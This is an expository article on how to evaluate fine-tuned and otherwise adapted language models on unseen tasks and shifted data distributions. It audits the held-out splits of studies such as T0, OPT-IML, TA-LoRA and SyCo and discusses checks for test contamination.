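# Evaluating adapted language models on unseen tasks and on unseen data distributions

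## Adapted models, tasks and data distributions

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous text corpus to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), after which it can classify, summarise and answer questions to some degree. Adaptation is any further training for particular uses, whether it changes all the model's weights or only a small added part. The base model is the model as it was before the adaptation under study. Developers adapt models largely for economic reasons. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* (2025) notes that a giant general-purpose model is too expensive or too slow for many uses, so developers tune a smaller one for the job. Once deployed, though, these models routinely get requests that their developers did not tune them for.

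Such requests can be new in two ways. A model tuned to classify hotel reviews as positive or negative may receive tweets to classify, or it may receive hotel reviews with a different question. Researchers measured the two separately before today's large models arrived. *Raise a Child in Large Language Model* (2021), which proposed a way to fine-tune Google's early language model BERT, tested "domain generalization" and "task generalization" in two experiments.

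### Forms of adaptation

Full fine-tuning, the plainest form, goes on training every weight in the model, now on labelled examples of the task. Each example is a pair: an input $x$, such as a review, and the wanted output $y$, such as the word "positive". The optimiser starts from the pretrained weights and changes all of them so as to raise

$$\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_{t}\log P_\Phi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}),$$

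where $P_\Phi$ is the model with weights $\Phi$ and $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the output. In words, each token of the right answer should become more probable, given the input and the part of the answer that precedes it. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, point out the drawback, which is that every task ends up with its own full copy of the model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, one copy takes about 350 gigabytes and a hundred copies about 35 terabytes.

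Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is now the most common kind of adapter, a small set of trainable parameters added to a frozen model. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA keeps $W_0$ fixed and computes with $W_0 + BA$, where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. If $W_0$ is a square matrix of side 4,096 and $r = 8$, training updates 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so at the first step the adapted model behaves exactly like the base model. After training, the operator can add $BA$ to $W_0$, so that the adapted model needs no extra computation to run, and can later subtract it to switch to another task's pair. In one GPT-3 configuration each adapter takes 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapters and the base model fit into about 354 gigabytes, whereas a hundred fully fine-tuned models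 need 35 terabytes.

Prompt tuning trains even fewer parameters. A language model looks up a vector for each input token in a fixed table. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) places a few extra vectors, which need not match any word, before these and trains only the extra ones. For a model with 11 billion weights, five such vectors contain 20,480 trainable numbers. Prefix tuning, a closely related method, also puts trained vectors inside the layers. The argument for freezing everything else is that the prompt then contains the task definition, separate from the parameters used for general language ability. If that separation holds, it should help when the inputs change.

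Multi-task training draws on several tasks at once. A task whose labelled examples the developer uses before the test is a source task, and the task on which an evaluator then tests the adapted model is the target task. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically Inspired Coordination of Parameter Selection and Update Strength*, write the general aim as minimising a weighted sum of losses,

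$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lambda_k\,L_k(\theta_0,\theta_k),$$

in which all $K$ source tasks share the parameters $\theta_0$, the parameters $\theta_k$ belong to task $k$ alone, and $\lambda_k$ sets how much task $k$ counts. Some methods do without the $\theta_k$. The recipe in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) is to write every dataset out as plain-language prompts and answers, shuffle all the examples together and train one model on the mixture, with a limit on how heavily the largest datasets count. This is possible because prompts put the inputs of quite different tasks into one format, a change from older machine learning that Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Evaluating and Improving Robustness in Large Language Models*. Other methods keep the split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Task Learning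 through Task-Adaptive Low-Rank Representation*, build their method, TA-LoRA, from one matrix that every task shares and a tiny matrix for each task, and train the two at different learning rates.

Test-time adaptation updates the model during deployment on unlabelled test inputs, so it needs a loss that can be computed without the right answers. For image classifiers, *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) uses the entropy of the prediction, $-\sum_c p_c\log p_c$, which is low when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class. Tent lowers this entropy batch by batch, changing only the scales and shifts in the normalisation layers, which make up less than 1% of the parameters. A confident prediction can still be wrong, and the update then strengthens the error.

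For language models, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models*, minimise the perplexity of the input instead. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigns to each token, so it is high for text to which the model assigns low probability. The method relies on the same weights predicting both the user's question, which is available at test time, and the answer, which is not. A small weight update that makes the question more probable will also make the right answer more probable if the gradients for question and answer do not point in opposing directions, which is an assumption about the data. Some methods make a few such updates for a single prompt and then restore the old weights, which *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs* (2026) calls adapt-and-reset.

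These forms of adaptation can be combined freely because they involve different aspects of training. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and prompt tuning differ in which parameters are trained, while multi-task training concerns where the examples come from and test-time adaptation concerns when the parameters change. For example, SyCo, the method in the 2026 paper on parameter selection, trains low-rank components on eight source tasks and continues to update some of them during the test.

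### Tasks and distributions

To decide whether a test is new, an evaluator needs a definition of "task", and the literature has more than one. Zhuang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning*, define a task as a set of labels plus a decision function, and they put the inputs and their distribution into a separate object, the domain. That suits a classifier built for one job. A language model takes text and returns text whatever the job is, so something has to indicate which job the user means. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, accordingly define each task through a natural-language instruction and a set of inputs with their outputs. Putting the two together gives a task $t$ four parts:

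$$t=(\mathcal{X}_t,\ \mathcal{Y}_t,\ I_t,\ f_t).$$

$\mathcal{X}_t$ is the space of possible inputs, $\mathcal{Y}_t$ the space of allowed outputs, $I_t$ the instruction, and $f_t$ the rule that links each input to its correct output. A model $M_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$ gets the input $x$ right when $M_\theta(I_t,x)=f_t(x)$. (Where several answers are acceptable, $f_t(x)$ is a set and the model's answer has to fall inside it.)

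A data distribution $P$ over $\mathcal{X}_t$ gives the probability of each input. The distribution is not part of the task, so the same task can be posed over many distributions, and many tasks can share one.

Suppose a booking site adapts a model on its hotel reviews, which guests write in several languages, and instructs it to decide whether the writer is pleased or displeased. The site later applies the model to tweets that mention hotels. These texts are shorter and full of slang and sarcasm, and a line like "love a 3am fire alarm" means the opposite of its literal wording. The inputs are still short texts, the outputs are still "positive" and "negative", and the rule is still to label each text by the writer's attitude, so only $P$ has changed. If someone then asks the model which language each of the original reviews is in, $P$ is the same as during adaptation, but the instruction,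 the outputs and the rule are different.

| | Inputs come from | Instruction | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | hotel reviews | Is the writer pleased? | positive, negative |
| Same task, shifted data | tweets about hotels | Is the writer pleased? | positive, negative |
| New task, same inputs | hotel reviews | Which language is this? | English, Spanish, French and so on |

In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a model to predict the sentiment of Amazon reviews, then test it on sentiment datasets from other sources, including Yelp. They also test models on tasks the models were not tuned for. For example, they ask a model tuned to write summaries to write questions.

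The two kinds of change are harder to separate in real datasets than in the table. Yelp's labels are ratings from 1 to 5, whereas the Amazon task has two labels, so the evaluators counted ratings above 3.5 as positive and those below it as negative. This rule makes a three-star review negative, but another evaluator might have dropped the middling reviews instead. *A Survey on Transfer Learning in Natural Language Processing* (2020) describes a review labelled "negative" in the source data and "neutral" in the target data. By the definition above, that is a change of task, even though both datasets would be called sentiment analysis.

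Terminology also varies between papers. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) defines a domain to include outputs as well as inputs, and uses "domain adaptation" for the special case where the input and output spaces stay the same and only the probabilities change. *Bayesian Transfer Learning* (2023) notes that transfer learning has no standard technical definition yet. "Task" has no settled meaning either. In the 2021 paper on multi-task prompting, it means a general ability tested by a group of datasets, so a second sentiment dataset would be a new dataset but the same task.

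### Two averages

Let a developer adapt a model on $K$ source tasks, with the training inputs for task $k$ coming from a distribution $P_k$. Let $s$ be a score that compares the model's output with the correct one, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For each source task the evaluator chooses a collection $\mathcal{Q}_k$ of distributions that differ from $P_k$. The first quantity to measure is the expected score over shifted distributions of the source tasks:

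$$A_{\text{data}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ \mathbb{E}_{Q\sim\mathcal{Q}_k}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\big[\,s\big(M_\theta(I_k,x),\,f_k(x)\big)\big].$$

For the second, the evaluator chooses a collection $\mathcal{T}$ of tasks, none of which served as a source, each with its own inputs from $P_t$:

$$A_{\text{task}}=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim\mathcal{T}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t}\big[\,s\big(M_\theta(I_t,x),\,f_t(x)\big)\big].$$

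Each formula averages the scores of individual answers over the inputs of one distribution, then averages the results over distributions or tasks. In practice, the outer averages cover only a few distributions or tasks. The SyCo evaluation by Zhang and colleagues, for example, uses altered inputs for eight source tasks to test unseen distributions, and ten tasks absent from source training to test unseen tasks. Both averages depend on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}_k$ or $\mathcal{T}$ as well as on the model. With test-time adaptation, $\theta$ changes as the inputs arrive, so the score can also depend on their order.

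The ordinary test score uses held-out examples from $P_k$ itself, so it measures neither quantity. Papers do not always label these measurements differently. TA-LoRA and SyCo come from overlapping teams and use the same eight source datasets, but they define unseen data differently. In the TA-LoRA paper of Zhang and colleagues, "Unseen Data" means held-out examples from the training distribution, while in the SyCo paper it means held-out inputs that the evaluators have deliberately perturbed, so only the SyCo results estimate $A_{\text{data}}$.

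Which average matters depends on who will use the model. A hotel chain that will only ever ask about sentiment needs $A_{\text{data}}$, because its guests will change how they write. A firm that rents out one adapted model to customers who write their own instructions will find $A_{\text{task}}$ more useful. Both matter for agents, which are systems that carry out sequences of varied steps. *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer* identifies agents as especially reliant on skills that carry over between domains. An operator who uses LoRA can easily avoid part of the problem by detaching the adapter and leaving new tasks to the base model. But then something has to recognise each new task as new, and that task gets no benefit from the sources.

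One change to a method can raise $A_{\text{data}}$ and lower $A_{\text{task}}$, even though both averages come from the same weights and a stronger base model or cleaner training labels should improve both. The result can be a rank reversal, where method A beats method B on one kind of test and loses to it on the other. Source training doesn't rule this out, because its loss measures performance on $P_k$ and contains neither average.

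For example, longer training on sentiment could teach the booking site's model to ignore spelling, slang and language and to answer "positive" or "negative" whatever the text. The site wants this behavior for tweets, but it would also lead the model to answer "negative" when asked which language a Spanish review is in.

A user who cares about both tests then has to decide how much weight to give each. For example, if method A scored 84 on shifted data and 74 on new tasks, and method B scored 82 and 77, A would have the higher weighted average only if shifted data got more than 60% of the weight. This calculation can help one user choose a method, but it doesn't explain why the scores diverged. The change may have altered what the model carried over from its sources, or the two tests may have differed in something besides novelty, such as how much the model could learn about the target task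 before it answered.

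## Holding out tasks, and checking that they are new

An evaluator who reports $A_{\text{task}}$ has to choose tasks that were not used as sources, but a task can meet that condition and still be nearly identical to a source. Suppose the booking site tests its sentiment model on hotel reviews from a rival site. A paper could call this an unseen task because the rival's dataset was not a source, even though the model was trained on almost the same task. To interpret a score on "unseen tasks", a reader needs to know how similar the targets are to the sources and whether the base model was trained on the targets before adaptation.

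### Four levels of novelty

New examples are held-out examples of a source task from the same distribution as its training examples, such as hotel reviews that the booking site kept back. Shifted data are inputs for a source task from a different distribution, such as the tweets about hotels. A new dataset is one that adaptation did not include, although it included other datasets for the same type of task. For the booking site's model, restaurant reviews with one to five stars would be a new dataset. A new task type is one for which adaptation included no datasets, such as naming the language of a review.

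A new dataset changes the distribution $P$ and usually parts of the task too, as with Yelp's five-point ratings. A new task type has a rule $f_t$ that differs in kind from that of every source, and its instruction and outputs normally differ too.

The levels are not ordered by difficulty. A model may perform better on clean restaurant reviews than on hotel reviews full of typing errors. Whether something counts as a new task type or only a new dataset also depends on how someone has sorted datasets into types.

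Even so, a score can change a lot when the level changes. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* presents three models, T0, T0+ and T0++. All three start from the same base model with 11 billion weights and use the same settings, but T0+ is trained on more datasets than T0, and T0++ on more still. Some test datasets therefore change level from one model to the next. The accuracies below are means over several prompts.

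| Test dataset | Type | While the type was new | After the change | New level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | sentence completion | 33.6 (T0) | 86.1 (T0+) | new examples |
| COPA | sentence completion | 90.0 (T0) | 92.2 (T0+) | new dataset |
| StoryCloze | sentence completion | 92.4 (T0) | 96.4 (T0+) | new dataset |
| WSC | coreference | 62.2 (T0+) | 70.3 (T0++) | new examples |
| Winogrande | coreference | 62.5 (T0+) | 66.4 (T0++) | new dataset |

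HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short text, gained more than 52 points when its own training examples were added to the mixture. That addition also gave COPA and StoryCloze a related dataset in the mixture, and they gained 2 and 4 points. The comparison is imperfect because those two had little room to improve above 90 and each sibling model adds several datasets at once. But the coreference datasets started from nearly equal scores, and the one added to the mixture still gained about twice as much as the related one. Differences of a few points on one dataset are weak evidence anyway, since the score on RTE went from 80.8 to 67.5 to 85.3 across the three models even though all of them left its task type out of training.

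### Holding out whole types: T0 and OPT-IML

The T0 developers sorted 62 English datasets into 12 types and kept four types out of T0's training. These were natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), coreference resolution (deciding what a pronoun refers to), word sense disambiguation and sentence completion. The developers chose inference partly because most people can do it without being trained. Eleven datasets from the four types made up the main test. The developers also tested T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that tests language models on difficult and unusual skills.

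This design needs a list of task types, and the T0 paper acknowledges how arbitrary such a list is. T0's developers would in principle have preferred to sort by content, since a history exam and a physics exam are different tasks even if both are multiple-choice. But they could not find a workable boundary around "commonsense" questions, so they sorted question-answering datasets by format. As a result, multiple-choice questions about everyday situations stayed in the training mixture, while COPA, in which a model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event, was held out because it counted as sentence completion. COPA's format was therefore new to the model, but it is much less clear that the skill it tests was new.

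Some decisions about similar task types could have gone the other way. T0's developers held out sentence completion because it might be too similar to inference, but they kept paraphrase identification in training, although critics thought it too similar as well. They gave two reasons. First, two sentences are paraphrases only if each follows from the other, whereas inference runs in one direction, and one of the developers found almost no true paraphrases among the entailment examples of two inference datasets. Second, earlier work had found that training on a paraphrase dataset before RTE gave worse results than training on RTE alone. The second reason is weaker than it looks, because it concerns a model that is later trained on inference. T0 gets no inference training, so training on paraphrases might still help it.

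Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, tested three of the four levels in one study but did not test on shifted data. They merged eight collections into 1,991 tasks in more than 100 categories, counting every dataset as a task. They held out some categories completely, such as word analogy and grammar correction, to test new task types. In other categories, they trained on some datasets and held out the rest to test new datasets. They also held out the original validation and test sets for some training tasks to test new examples. Keeping the levels separate was useful because more source tasks raised the scores on new task types and new datasets but not the score on new examples.

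Merging eight collections can put the same text on both sides of the split under different names, a problem that a small study doesn't have. This happens because people have built several tasks from one source, such as question answering and question rewriting from the same passages. Iyer and colleagues checked for shared text using 13-grams, or runs of 13 consecutive tokens. For each pair of a training task and an evaluation task, they computed the share of evaluation examples that had any 13-gram in common with the training examples. Where the share was above 1%, as it was for about 14,000 pairs, they read the pair by hand and judged whether training on one task would give an unfair advantage on the other. The finished benchmark has 1,545 training tasks and 122 evaluation tasks, which make about 188,000 possible pairs, so the automatic step cut the reading to roughly a thirteenth. When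 they confirmed a problem, they removed one of the two tasks. They kept pairs that only shared a broad resource such as Wikipedia and had unrelated answers.

A 13-gram search detects only shared text, so it would find no match between two sentiment datasets with no sentence in common, even though both test the same skill. Iyer and colleagues therefore also went through the whole collection by hand to find datasets that belonged to a held-out category but had been given a different label.

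### The "Unseen Task" track in three Chinese-language studies

The track names "Unseen Data" and "Unseen Task" in the TA-LoRA and SyCo papers come from *Multitask Pre-training of Modular Prompt for Chinese Few-Shot Learning* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2022). Its method, MP2, trains a set of prompts on 38 Chinese datasets, then selects and combines some of them for each target. The "Unseen Data" track has seven of those 38 datasets, with some examples held out for testing, and the "Unseen Task" track has seven datasets from outside the 38.

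The two tracks have the same composition, according to the paper's labels. Each contains two text classification datasets, two inference datasets, and one dataset each for reading comprehension, multiple-choice questions and keyword extraction. Every task type in the "Unseen Task" track therefore had at least one dataset in training, so the track tests new datasets rather than new task types.

Even that is doubtful for one of the seven. Sun and colleagues trained on a news-topic dataset called Toutiao-TC and held out one called TNews. They cite a public repository as the source of each, and the two repositories have the same name, including the same spelling mistake. The repositories belong to different accounts, and the datasets have 14 and 15 labels, so they may not be identical. But if one is a copy or a revision of the other, test examples could have been in the training data. Sun and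 colleagues describe removing examples to prevent leakage only for the "Unseen Data" track.

TA-LoRA and SyCo take their datasets, including their eight shared sources, from this collection but train new models. TA-LoRA's "Unseen Task" track has eight targets, and SyCo's has the same eight plus CoteDp and CCPM. Three of the ten, FinRE, CoteDp and CCPM, were among MP2's 38 training datasets. The "unseen" label is still correct because neither TA-LoRA nor SyCo trained on them. But a dataset is unseen only relative to a particular training run, so one paper can't copy the label from another.

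The table pairs each of TA-LoRA's eight targets with its closest source. The type labels come from the TA-LoRA paper (Zhang and colleagues), and the domains from the later SyCo paper (Zhang and colleagues), which changed two of them.

| Target | Closest source | Type of target / source | Domain of target / source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCNLI | CMNLI | natural language inference / same | general / same |
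| TNews | THUCNews | text classification / same | general / same |
| DRCD | CMRC-2018 | reading comprehension / same | general / same |
| ChnSent | Amazon | sentiment analysis / same | shopping reviews / same |
| FinRE | SanWen | relation extraction / same | financial / literature |
| LCQMC | BQ | question matching / semantic matching | general / financial |
| COTE-BD | COTE-MFW | aspect-based sentiment analysis / opinion mining | history / shopping reviews |
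| C3 | none | multiple-choice questions / none | general / none |

Five of the eight targets have the same type label as a source. LCQMC and COTE-BD have different labels, but only the wording differs. In both LCQMC and BQ, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing, and Sun and colleagues gave them one label. COTE-BD and COTE-MFW come from the same 2018 paper on finding what an opinion is about, and the MP2 study gave them one label too. In the remaining target, C3, the model reads a document and picks the answer to a question from a list, and none of the sources is multiple-choice. But C3 is new mainly in format, because CMRC-2018 also has the model answer questions about a passage, and the TA-LoRA paper counts C3 as reading comprehension in its appendix.

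The same appendix describes the target tasks as different from the sources "in both format and objective", and gives inference and reading comprehension as examples. The table in the appendix contradicts this by listing both types among the sources. The SyCo paper describes the tasks more accurately in the same place, as absent from source training, "although broad task types and domains can overlap".

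The domain labels changed as well. TA-LoRA's table lists OCNLI as biomedical and ChnSent as financial, whereas SyCo's lists OCNLI as general and ChnSent as shopping reviews. With the older labels, a reader could attribute a poor OCNLI score to medical vocabulary and a good one to transfer across domains. With the newer labels, OCNLI, TNews, DRCD and ChnSent each match a source in both type and domain, though the labels are coarse. These four datasets make up half of TA-LoRA's "Unseen Task" track, so half the track is then about as close to the sources as new datasets can be.

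If $A_{\text{dataset}}$ is the average over the seven targets with a close relative and $A_{\text{type}}$ is the score on C3, the published average is

$$A_{\text{task}}=\tfrac{7}{8}A_{\text{dataset}}+\tfrac{1}{8}A_{\text{type}}.$$

A method that gained 4 points on each of the seven datasets and lost 16 on C3 would still come out 1.5 points ahead on average. TA-LoRA leads full fine-tuning on the average but trails it on C3, by 42.0 to 48.1. One dataset can't show how a method handles new task types, so the average supports a claim only about new datasets of familiar types. The two datasets that SyCo adds change this only a little. CoteDp is a third dataset from the COTE family. CCPM, in which the model picks the line of verse closest in meaning to a sentence, has the multiple-choice format that the sources lack, but SyCo labels it semantic matching, like two of the sources.

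The following table places the five designs on the four levels.

| | New examples | Shifted data | New dataset | New task type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | | | | four held-out types, BIG-bench |
| OPT-IML | seen tasks | | partly held-out categories | fully held-out categories |
| MP2 | "Unseen Data" | | "Unseen Task" | |
| TA-LoRA | "Unseen Data" | | seven of eight in "Unseen Task" | C3 |
| SyCo | | "Unseen Data" (perturbed inputs) | eight of ten in "Unseen Task" | C3 and, by format, CCPM |

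A test task can have a close relative among the source tasks and still be useful, but the distance between them has to be chosen deliberately. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether agents improve with experience on business tasks, shows why. If the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, agents may improve by reusing a template. A lack of improvement is also uninformative when the training and test tasks are unrelated, because there was nothing to transfer. *GDPevo* therefore specifies in advance which parts of each test task have a counterpart in training, what knowledge should carry over, and what changes. For an existing benchmark, a table like the audit above provides a rough version of this.

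### What the base model has already met

A target that differs from every source may still have appeared in the base model's earlier training, which used far more text than any adaptation does. Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, distinguish two cases. In test data contamination, the earlier training included the test examples with their labels. In task contamination, it included other examples of the same task, so the model has been trained on the task even if every test example is new.

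The T0 developers searched for test examples in C4, the public web corpus on which their base model had trained. They split each test input into blocks of 16 tokens, looked for exact matches, and read the flagged examples. This search catches every overlap of at least 32 tokens, because any run that long contains a complete block, but it also flags some shorter overlaps. They found no matches among 1,767 Winogrande examples. They found 912 among 10,000 HellaSwag examples, with the correct continuation on the same web page as the matched text. In ANLI, an inference dataset, about a third of the premises matched but only 6 of 1,000 hypotheses did, and a model can't answer from the premise alone.

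A match shows only that the text was available to the model. The base model scored 27.0 on HellaSwag, where guessing among four options gives 25, so the 9% overlap had barely helped it in this format. GPT-3's developers estimated a larger overlap for LAMBADA, a word-prediction dataset, with 57% of the test examples appearing in their model's training set.

Practice at a task is harder to detect, because there is no specific text to search for. Li and Flanigan tried four detection methods on 12 models, from GPT-3 to Vicuna. They searched training data for examples of the task, prompted models to produce such examples, checked whether a model's output matched a dataset's answer word for word, and compared performance on datasets released before and after each model's training data was collected. A positive result from any of the first three is strong evidence of contamination, but finding nothing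 means little, since the examples may be there in another format. Comparing release dates rarely misses contamination, but the results can also reflect anything else that changed over time.

The date comparison covered 136 pairings of a model with an older dataset and 56 with a newer one. Models beat the majority baseline, which always gives the most common label, significantly more often on the older datasets. Li and Flanigan found no relation between release date and the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuned models ($R^2=0.001$), which is evidence against the explanation that the newer datasets were harder.

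They counted examples of each task in the tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two models tuned from LLaMA, and compared each model's score with LLaMA's. With a little reworking, their results show that the score rose by between 7 and 15 points in all five cases with more than one example of the task, but rose in only four of the 18 cases where they found none. The gains in the five cases, which might otherwise be credited to generalisation, went with at most 33 examples of the task.

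They also found that on Spider, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, the number of reference answers a model reproduced exactly correlated strongly with its accuracy ($R=0.88$). Some of this correlation would exist without contamination, because queries follow a strict syntax and a model that is good at the task will often produce the reference answer. The models in the study are long out of date, so their weak scores on new datasets don't show how current models would perform, but the methods can still be used.

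Developers now deliberately give models practice at the test task. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use the phrase "training on the test task" for the growing set of practices that draw on knowledge of the evaluation tasks during training. They do not regard this as cheating, but it distorts comparisons between models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, newer models seemed to be more accurate than older ones pretrained with the same amount of computation. To correct for this, they fine-tune every model on the same task-relevant data before the test. They found that old and new models then followed the same scaling law.

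The adjustment suits a comparison between base models, but it can't make a test of unseen tasks valid, because every adjusted model has been trained on the task. The test then measures ability after equal preparation.

Training examples similar to the test data can affect results even when the model has not been trained on the target task. *The Right Time Matters* (2024) examined instruction tuning, which is multi-task training on tasks phrased as instructions, and measured how similar the training data seen up to each checkpoint were to the test data. The researchers then trained models on the data in three different orders. When examples highly similar to the test set appeared earlier in training, scores on unseen tasks improved sooner. Because the experiment varied the order of the examples, it supports a claim about when generalisation appears, but it does not show that similar examples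 are the only cause. It is still evidence against treating task types as fully separate.

*Soft contamination* studies training texts that match a test item in content but share no n-grams with it. Earlier work examined whether these semantic duplicates help a model on the items they duplicate. This study also considers test items that have no duplicate, and calls improvement on them "shallow generalization". A model that improves in this way has learned something real about the benchmark, but it might not improve on a different benchmark for the same ability.

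Contamination in a base model can bias a comparison of adaptation methods even when all the methods start from that model. Suppose the base model already scores 70 on a target because its developers trained it on that task. Method A barely changes the model and keeps the 70. Method B learns something from the sources that adds 5 points on the target, but it also disturbs the practised skill and loses 8, so it ends at 67. Method A scores higher on the "unseen task" without having transferred anything. On a task that the base model had never practised, B would have no such skill to disturb and could score higher than A. A contaminated target can therefore test how well each method preserves the base model rather than how well it transfers, and this can reverse the ranking.

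### Checks that remain possible

Evaluators can no longer assume that the tasks held out from T0's training in 2021 are new to a current base model. T0's developers published their prompts for 177 datasets, and T0++ was trained on several of the datasets used to test T0. Iyer and colleagues give the example of COPA, which by 2022 existed in prompted form in at least four public collections meant for training or for studies of transfer. Anyone who has since tuned a model on such collections has probably included inference, coreference and sentence completion tasks, and the developers of many current models do not disclose which data they used.

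The Chinese datasets have the same problem. In the TA-LoRA paper, Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as "intentionally selected to be independent of widely used benchmarks" to reduce the risk of leakage from pretraining. But in their table, they credit four of the eight source datasets to the 2020 paper that introduced CLUE, a standard benchmark for Chinese. (Sun and colleagues credit one of the four, SanWen, to a different paper.) All eight target datasets were public by the time Sun and colleagues used them in 2022, two years before the release of the base model, Qwen2.5.

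The easiest check is to run the base model, before any adaptation, on every target with the same prompts and scoring. The T0 paper does this, and shows that the RTE score rose from 53.0, close to guessing, to 80.8. TA-LoRA's main table compares eight methods but has no row for unadapted Qwen2.5, so the table doesn't show how much of the "Unseen Task" average the model could already reach before adaptation.

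A high base score may come from contamination or from broad ability, and in either case less of the adapted model's score can be attributed to the sources. A low base score doesn't prove that the task is new, since the base model may have the skill but fail to understand the format. Adding a few worked examples to the base model's prompt helps to distinguish a missing skill from a problem with the format.

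Freshly written tests remove the doubt about whether the model has already seen the test examples, provided that the examples were written after the base model's developers gathered their data and have stayed private. Li and Flanigan discuss FOMC, a financial dataset that was officially released after the training cutoff of the GPT-3 models. Later versions of GPT-3 still did suspiciously well on it. FOMC's creators had run early experiments on those models, and Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI used the submitted data for updates. An evaluator who sends a secret test to a hosted model may therefore be able to use it only once.

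New text can still test an old task. A sentiment dataset written this week contains new examples of a task that every current model has practised heavily. To create a new type of task, the evaluator has to invent the rules as well as the text. *GDPevo* partly does this. It breaks the procedures of a fictional business environment into small rules, spreads them over five training tasks, and recombines them in five test tasks. The combinations are new by construction, and the evaluator knows exactly which rules the model could have learned from the training tasks.

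An overlap search is still useful for the training data that the evaluator controls. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often agents exploit shortcuts, reviews several ways information about a test can reach a model, and these need different searches. Samples with a common origin can end up on both sides of a split, as may have happened with TNews, and finding them requires a record of where each dataset came from. String matching misses near-duplicates and paraphrases, so finding those means comparing texts by meaning.

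*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports a fuller search, which compared 1,535 training tasks for agents with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, or about five million possible pairs. The search combined exact matching of text spans, retrieval of near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning, and it used the full task descriptions. It left out reference answers, so it would not catch a training task that revealed an answer without resembling the question.

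*BAITBENCH* also lists repeated use of the same held-out set, a route that no search of the data can detect. Each time a developer looks at the test score and changes a setting, a little information about the test enters the method. T0's developers avoided this by choosing their checkpoint using only validation data from the training tasks. Iyer and colleagues made their design choices on 35 evaluation tasks and kept 87 others for the final test. In the SyCo paper, Zhang and colleagues report that they tuned all settings by grid search on "the validation set" and that the "Unseen Data" inputs come from the validation sets of the source tasks. If these are the same examples, the reported scores are somewhat too high.

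These searches can cover the base model's own training data only if its developers have published that data, as happened with C4. Otherwise, an overlap search can support the claim that the sources do not contain the target, but it cannot show whether the base model saw the target in training.

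## Holding out data distributions, and crossing them with tasks

To estimate $A_{\text{data}}$, an evaluator keeps the source tasks and changes the input distribution. As with tasks, the evaluator has to choose what to hold out, because "unseen data" can mean several things. For the booking site, it could mean tweets, next year's reviews, or this year's reviews with typing errors added. A model that handles one of these may fail on another.

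### Three kinds of shift

A labelled dataset is a sample from a joint distribution of inputs and outputs, which factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

In an input shift, often called covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes but the labeling rule $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. The tweets about hotels are an example, because a sarcastic line should get the same label wherever it appears but is far more common on social media than in reviews.

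The label frequencies $P(y)$ can also change while the distribution of texts within each label stays the same. Suppose the booking site's model correctly classifies 98% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones. When one review in ten is negative, its overall accuracy is 95.2%. If a bad summer makes half the reviews negative, overall accuracy falls to 84%. An evaluator who reports accuracy for each class separately will see that neither figure has changed.

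Finally, the labelling rule can change. The site might start labelling as negative a review that praises the room but complains about noise, which it used to label as positive. Strictly speaking, that makes a new task, but such changes still occur in tests of shifted data when two corpora use the same label names but different labelling rules, as with Yelp's three-star reviews. A model marked wrong on such an item has given the answer it learned to give, so making it more robust would not have helped.

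The names for these shifts can mislead because papers use them differently. In much of the machine-learning literature, "label shift" means a change in label frequencies. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues use it for a change in the rule relating inputs to labels in their 2023 GenBench taxonomy, which classifies tests of generalisation in language processing.

### Four ways to obtain shifted data

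The most common way to hold out a data distribution is to test on a dataset from another domain, as Yang and colleagues did when they trained on Amazon reviews and tested on Yelp. This shows whether the model works in that domain, but it is hard to tell why the score fell, because topic, length, label frequencies and labelling rule may all have changed together, and the new texts may be harder. Comparing the model with one trained on the new domain helps show how much of the fall comes from harder texts. If a model trained on Yelp scores 80 on Yelp, then a score of 78 for the Amazon model reflects hard texts more than the shift.

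Testing on a later period from the same source keeps more things constant. The site could adapt its model on reviews up to one December and test it on reviews from the following year. This is closest to what an operator faces, since every deployed model runs on data newer than its training data. But a single cut-off date tests only one transition, and one event, such as a strike, can dominate the result. Using several cut-off dates gives a better estimate.

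If the adaptation data come from several sources, the evaluator can train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each source. With five review sites, this takes five training runs and gives five scores, which show how much the result depends on the site. A single split needs only one training run. In *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, Martin and Roger (2026) trained on transcripts of AI agents working in two software environments and tested on transcripts from two others.

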